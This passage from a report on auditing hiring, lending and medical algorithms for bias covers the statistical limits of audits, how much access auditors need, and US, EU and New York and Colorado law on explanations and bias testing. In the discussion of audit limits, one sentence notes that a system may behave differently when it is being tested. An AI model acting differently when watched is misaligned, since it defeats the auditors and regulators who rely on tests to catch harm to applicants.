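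The method stops the model from using race or gender even when that would correct an error, a drawback that Kleinberg and colleagues' theory would predict. They give the example of managers who rate men accurately but give all women the lowest rating. A model can learn to ignore the women's ratings if it can use applicants' gender. Otherwise, it will underrate the women.

The experiments with real résumés used only 111 of them, all from information technology, and included no detailed job descriptions. Outsiders also rarely have the access to commercial models that the internal change requires. Despite these limits, the study is a reason to be careful with the reassuring results from Vohra and Ravikiran, who tested newer models but used minimal instructions. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias in that kind of setup.

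### What these audits can miss

An auditor who compares groups has to know which group each person belongs to. Hospitals often record race, but many lenders and employers don't. FinRegLab's researchers inferred race from names and addresses, which introduces errors. If two groups are the same size and the auditor misclassifies 20% of each, a real gap of 10 points will look like a gap of 6. An institution can reduce the problem by collecting the information separately and keeping it from the people and models that make decisions. Paired tests avoid the problem because the auditor chooses which group each application signals.

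An audit that compares outcomes is only as reliable as the outcome it measures. The hospital algorithm looked fair when the researchers measured spending and unfair when they measured illness. Even their count of chronic conditions may understate the problem, because people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to get a diagnosis, which is one reason the blood pressure and laboratory results are useful. In criminal justice, by contrast, auditors may have no good alternative to arrests and convictions. They can at least repeat the comparison with several outcomes and see whether the answer changes.

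Institutions see outcomes only for the people they accept, so their choices also determine which outcomes are recorded. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a manager who feels threatened by capable women and hires only those who interview badly. The women in the firm's records will then perform worse than their résumés suggest, and the model and the audit will both wrongly generalise this to all women. Obermeyer and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because the hospital had health records for patients whether or not they joined the programme. Where such records don't exist, researchers can sometimes compare strict and lenient decision-makers who handled similar cases, or an institution could accept a few people at random and see how they do.

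Small groups are hard to audit. With 100 people in each of two groups and success rates near 50%, an auditor has about an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Detecting a 2-point gap with the same reliability takes about 9,800 people per group. If one group makes up 1% of applicants, the auditor would need about 980,000 applicants to find that many. Paired tests help because auditors can create as many applications as they like. However, they often use names to signal group membership, which works poorly for many groups, such as disabled people, and names can suggest social class as well as race.

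Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan point out in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) that an auditor can rarely try every possible input, so finding no violation is only statistical evidence that there is none. For example, if a system mistreats a type of applicant that makes up one in every thousand, 300 random tests would miss it about three times in four. Realistic inputs are easy to produce for a flight search, but convincing résumés and medical records take work, and using real people's documents without consent may break privacy law. A system may also behave differently when it is being tested.

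Even a test that finds bias may not reveal its cause. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity had caused the bias, but the bias remained when they removed that language. They found a remedy but not the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the disparity because they had the label and the data. Researchers who can only query a system often have to guess at the cause. Someone who can read a simple model may have an advantage here, like the doctors who spotted the mistake about asthma.

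### How much access auditors need

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should at minimum be able to submit any inputs they choose and see the outputs. This doesn't expose the company's code or data. The same test works on any kind of model, even after the company retrains it, and auditors can run it before anyone uses the system. It also produces clear evidence because it shows what the system actually does, whereas a flaw in the training data may not affect the system's decisions.

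Cen and Alur accept that queries are often not enough. Queries can't show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and may not give a person enough information to challenge a decision. In those cases, Cen and Alur would give auditors specific kinds of extra access, such as to the probabilities behind a model's answers, but they think opening the entire development process is often unnecessary. Companies have legitimate worries about trade secrets and privacy, and auditors have limited time.

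The studies here suggest that the minimum is too low for many important cases. With queries alone, Obermeyer and colleagues could not have compared scores with patients' real health or traced the problem to the label. Kleinberg and colleagues' reruns need the training data, and Karvonen and Marks's repair needs the model's internals. Mullainathan also asks for training data, because a firm could build a hiring model that uses only applicants' colleges. That model would pass a test that changed applicants' names, but an auditor with the data could build a better model and show that the firm did not need to rely on college.

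Auditors with no official access are in an even weaker position. Le Merrer and colleagues, who focus on French law, warn that such auditors may break a website's terms of service. If they query the site to build an imitation of its algorithm, a court may give the results little weight, though journalists and whistleblowers can still use them.

Access also matters less if nobody has decided who must prove what. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, in which a starting presumption is rejected only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the law presumes that a system is fair, the auditor has to prove a disparity, and a company benefits when the audit is small. If the law presumes the opposite, the company has to prove that any disparity is below some limit. Even if there were no gap, the company would need about 10,700 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of proving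 that the gap is smaller than 2 points. A small employer couldn't supply that many, though a large bank easily could.

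## What the law requires by way of explanation and testing

The main American and European laws on automated decisions do not require institutions to use simple models. People who ask for "explainable" algorithms may want any of four things: reasons for the person affected, disclosure of how a system works, a model that people can understand, or tests for disparities. A law can require one of these without requiring the others.

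| Law | Reasons for the person | Disclosure of how the system works | Understandable model | Tests for disparities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Yes | No | No | Not expressly |
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Yes, if they ask | Yes, in outline | No | Not expressly |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (EU, mostly from December 2027) | Yes | Yes, to users and regulators | Users must be able to interpret its output | Developers must check their data for bias |
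| Local Law 144 (New York City) | No | In part | No | Yes |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado, from January 2027) | Yes | In part | No | No |

### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires an American lender that turns down an applicant to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, "your score was too low" is not a sufficient reason. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

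The commentary suggests several ways to pick the reasons, such as finding the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. The invented lender adds 20 points for living in the North and 10 for never missing a payment. An applicant from the South who has missed a payment is 10 points below average on district and 5 below on payments, so the notice would list both. Both reasons are accurate, but a clean payment record would have raised the score only to 70, 5 points short of approval. The notice also wouldn't show the racial gap in the lender's approval rates.

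Lenders use complex models despite this duty. In 2023, FinRegLab reported that lenders were using machine-learning models to decide hundreds of thousands of credit applications every week. It found that some post-hoc techniques gave reliable information about a model's behaviour, although no single tool was best for every regulatory task.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and Dun & Bradstreet did not adequately explain the assessment to her.

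*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its February 2025 ruling, says that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. The Court adds in its digest of the case that a complex model doesn't excuse a company from this duty. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The ruling therefore regulates the explanation and leaves the choice of model to the company.

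For credit scores, the court suggested that it may be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. The applicant from the South would learn that living in the North would have led to approval and that a clean payment record alone would not have. This explanation is more useful than the American notice for understanding what decided the case, but it still wouldn't reveal the gap in approval rates.

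If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant can see. Countries can't exempt all trade secrets.

The right mainly covers fully automated decisions. But in an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

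### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an understandable model. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. Neither article requires a simple model. A developer might be able to satisfy Article 13 with good instructions and a post-hoc explanation, but no court has yet ruled on whether that is enough.

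High-risk systems include many of those used in employment, education and credit assessment. According to the National Law Review (2026), the duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. It left Articles 13 and 86 unchanged, but Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so people probably can't use it until the rules that classify those systems apply.

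Even then, the act will not cover every system. A credit model that a bank starts using before December 2027 will be subject to the high-risk duties only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The act also requires developers of high-risk systems to look for and correct biases in their data that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They must examine the data used to build and test a system, which differs from comparing outcomes across groups once an institution uses it. The act sets no maximum disparity between groups.

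European law tightly restricts the use of data on matters such as ethnicity, religion and health, which makes it harder to compare groups. A new Article 4a lets developers use such data to find and correct bias when other data, including synthetic data, is not enough. Organisations that use AI systems can do the same, but the article expressly creates no duty for them to test. Both must delete the data once they have corrected the bias and must not let other parties see it. Read literally, the ban on sharing could keep the data from an independent auditor.

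### Using group membership

American law blocks many of the rules that count as improvements under the improvability theorem, because those rules can treat people with the same features differently depending on their group. Regulation B forbids lenders to consider race, religion, national origin or sex. Since 1991, federal employment law has forbidden employers to adjust test scores, or use different cutoffs, by race or sex. In 2023 the Supreme Court ended most race-conscious college admissions. Colleges may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, but they would lose that information too if they stopped reading essays.

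These bans also prevent the harm in the splitting theorem, where a college uses group membership to mark down everyone from the disadvantaged group. Lending law treats age more flexibly, allowing a statistically sound credit-scoring system to use it as long as the system doesn't count being 62 or older against anyone. Lawmakers can therefore let group membership count in a group's favor but not against it, though they haven't done this for race in ordinary credit scoring.

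A 2026 federal rule prohibits or restricts special-purpose credit programmes that target customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*. Lenders previously had more freedom to use these programmes to help particular groups.

The law is less clear on whether a lender may use race to develop a model that ignores race when scoring applicants. FinRegLab found that legal uncertainty had made lenders hesitate to use some automated methods for reducing disparities. Its experiments suggest that this caution makes lenders' models somewhat less accurate.

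### Disparate impact after the federal changes

Disparate-impact law lets people challenge a practice that has much worse results for one group, even if nobody intended this and the practice ignores group membership. The institution can answer that the practice serves a legitimate need, and the challenger can then point to a less discriminatory alternative. American lenders and employers therefore have a strong reason to test their models even where no law expressly requires it.

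In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. A year later the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lending, removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the bureau argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that this phrase does not refer to an action's effects. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that courts may disagree.

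The rule doesn't end disparate-impact claims under other laws. Congress wrote them into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so mortgage lenders still face them. Some states also have their own laws. But for credit cards and car loans, the federal duty to look for a less discriminatory alternative is now in serious doubt. None of the three main changes Steptoe describes affects the duty to give reasons, so federal lending law now puts more weight on explanation and less on testing.

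### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is one of the few laws that require a behavioural audit. An employer may not use certain automated hiring or promotion tools unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The audit compares groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the audit divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group to get an impact ratio, much like the one lenders use. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. That is the usual American warning line, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

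For a tool that scores candidates, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities among the top scorers, where they matter most. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but men get the ten highest scores. The impact ratio is 1, yet an employer that interviews only the top ten will meet no women. Like a paired test, the audit also does not measure whether the tool picks good candidates.

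Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits and found 116, in 44 reports. These covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The rest may not have broken the law, because employers have a lot of latitude in deciding whether it covers their tools. But the researchers could find a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

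Fifty-three percent of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons involving race rather than sex alone. An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so results for Indigenous applicants were often missing.

Many audits contained little information about the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if those employers set different cutoffs. If there isn't enough real data, auditors may use test data, and one audit used applicants' scores produced by a random-number function.

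Applicants' race or sex was also often unknown, with 83% of the audits missing this information for some people. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much that could matter. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants advanced, and *x* more applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from

*s* / (*n* + *x*) to (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

In the example with 100 men and 100 women, 50 applicants of unknown sex could put the women's impact ratio anywhere between 0.53 and 1.2, holding the men's rate at 0.5. In audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This assumes the worst case for each group, which is unlikely. If the unknown applicants had a similar mix of groups to the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

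The city has done little to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller reviewed its work in December 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the comptroller's team found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, whereas the city had found one. The comptroller said in a statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post on the blog of DCI Consulting, which sells the audits the law requires.

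This record is a warning for anyone who wants audits to replace explanations. Much of the trouble comes from weak rules about data and enforcement, which lawmakers could fix. But a company that chooses its own data and auditor, and faces no consequence for a bad result, has little reason to test its algorithm thoroughly.

### Colorado's change of approach

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the requirement to carry out impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

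The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* (2026) lists the duties as advance notice, record-keeping, plain-language explanations, a chance to correct data, and meaningful human review. Colorado has in effect dropped a duty aimed at disparities and kept rights for individuals. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state's attorney general must also adopt disclosure rules by that date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026).

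### Reasons as a means of contesting a decision

The strongest argument for explanations, which doesn't depend on fairness between groups, is that applicants can't challenge a mistake without knowing what the decision relied on. A lender might refuse someone because a credit bureau has confused two people with the same name, or because the lender's model misreads an unusual but harmless fact. The need for information to challenge a decision was central to the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* points out that the court linked the right to information with the rights to have a person review an automated decision and to contest it.

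An audit of the whole system can't establish whether a particular applicant was wrongly refused. It might show that a lender makes equally few mistakes about every group, but the lender could still have made one about that applicant. A large disparity between groups also doesn't prove that any particular applicant deserved a loan.

A behavioural test on one applicant's file can do much more. The lender, or a court-appointed expert, can change an entry in the file, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. The Court of Justice suggested essentially this test, which works for any model. If correcting a false entry turns a refusal into an approval, the applicant has a strong case.

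But the test shows only how the model uses a fact, and the applicant may object to the model using that fact at all. The applicant from the South could learn that the district decided the outcome and still need to know why the lender counts it, how well it predicts default, and which applicants it excludes. An audit of the whole system could help answer the last two questions.

Babic and Cohen also think reasons should help people judge whether anyone deserves blame, and they don't trust post-hoc explanations to do this. Rerunning the model partly avoids the problem, since it tests the model itself instead of a simplified imitation. But a model has no motives, so records of who chose the label and the variables, and why, would be more useful for deciding whether someone is to blame.

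One advantage of simple models is that applicants can more easily find errors in their data. An applicant scored on five facts can check all five and redo the sum. With 500 facts, the applicant may not know where to look, and several small errors could together cause a refusal that correcting any one of them would not reverse. A lender could reduce this problem by giving applicants their full file and rerunning the model after they correct it, but applicants would still have to find the errors.
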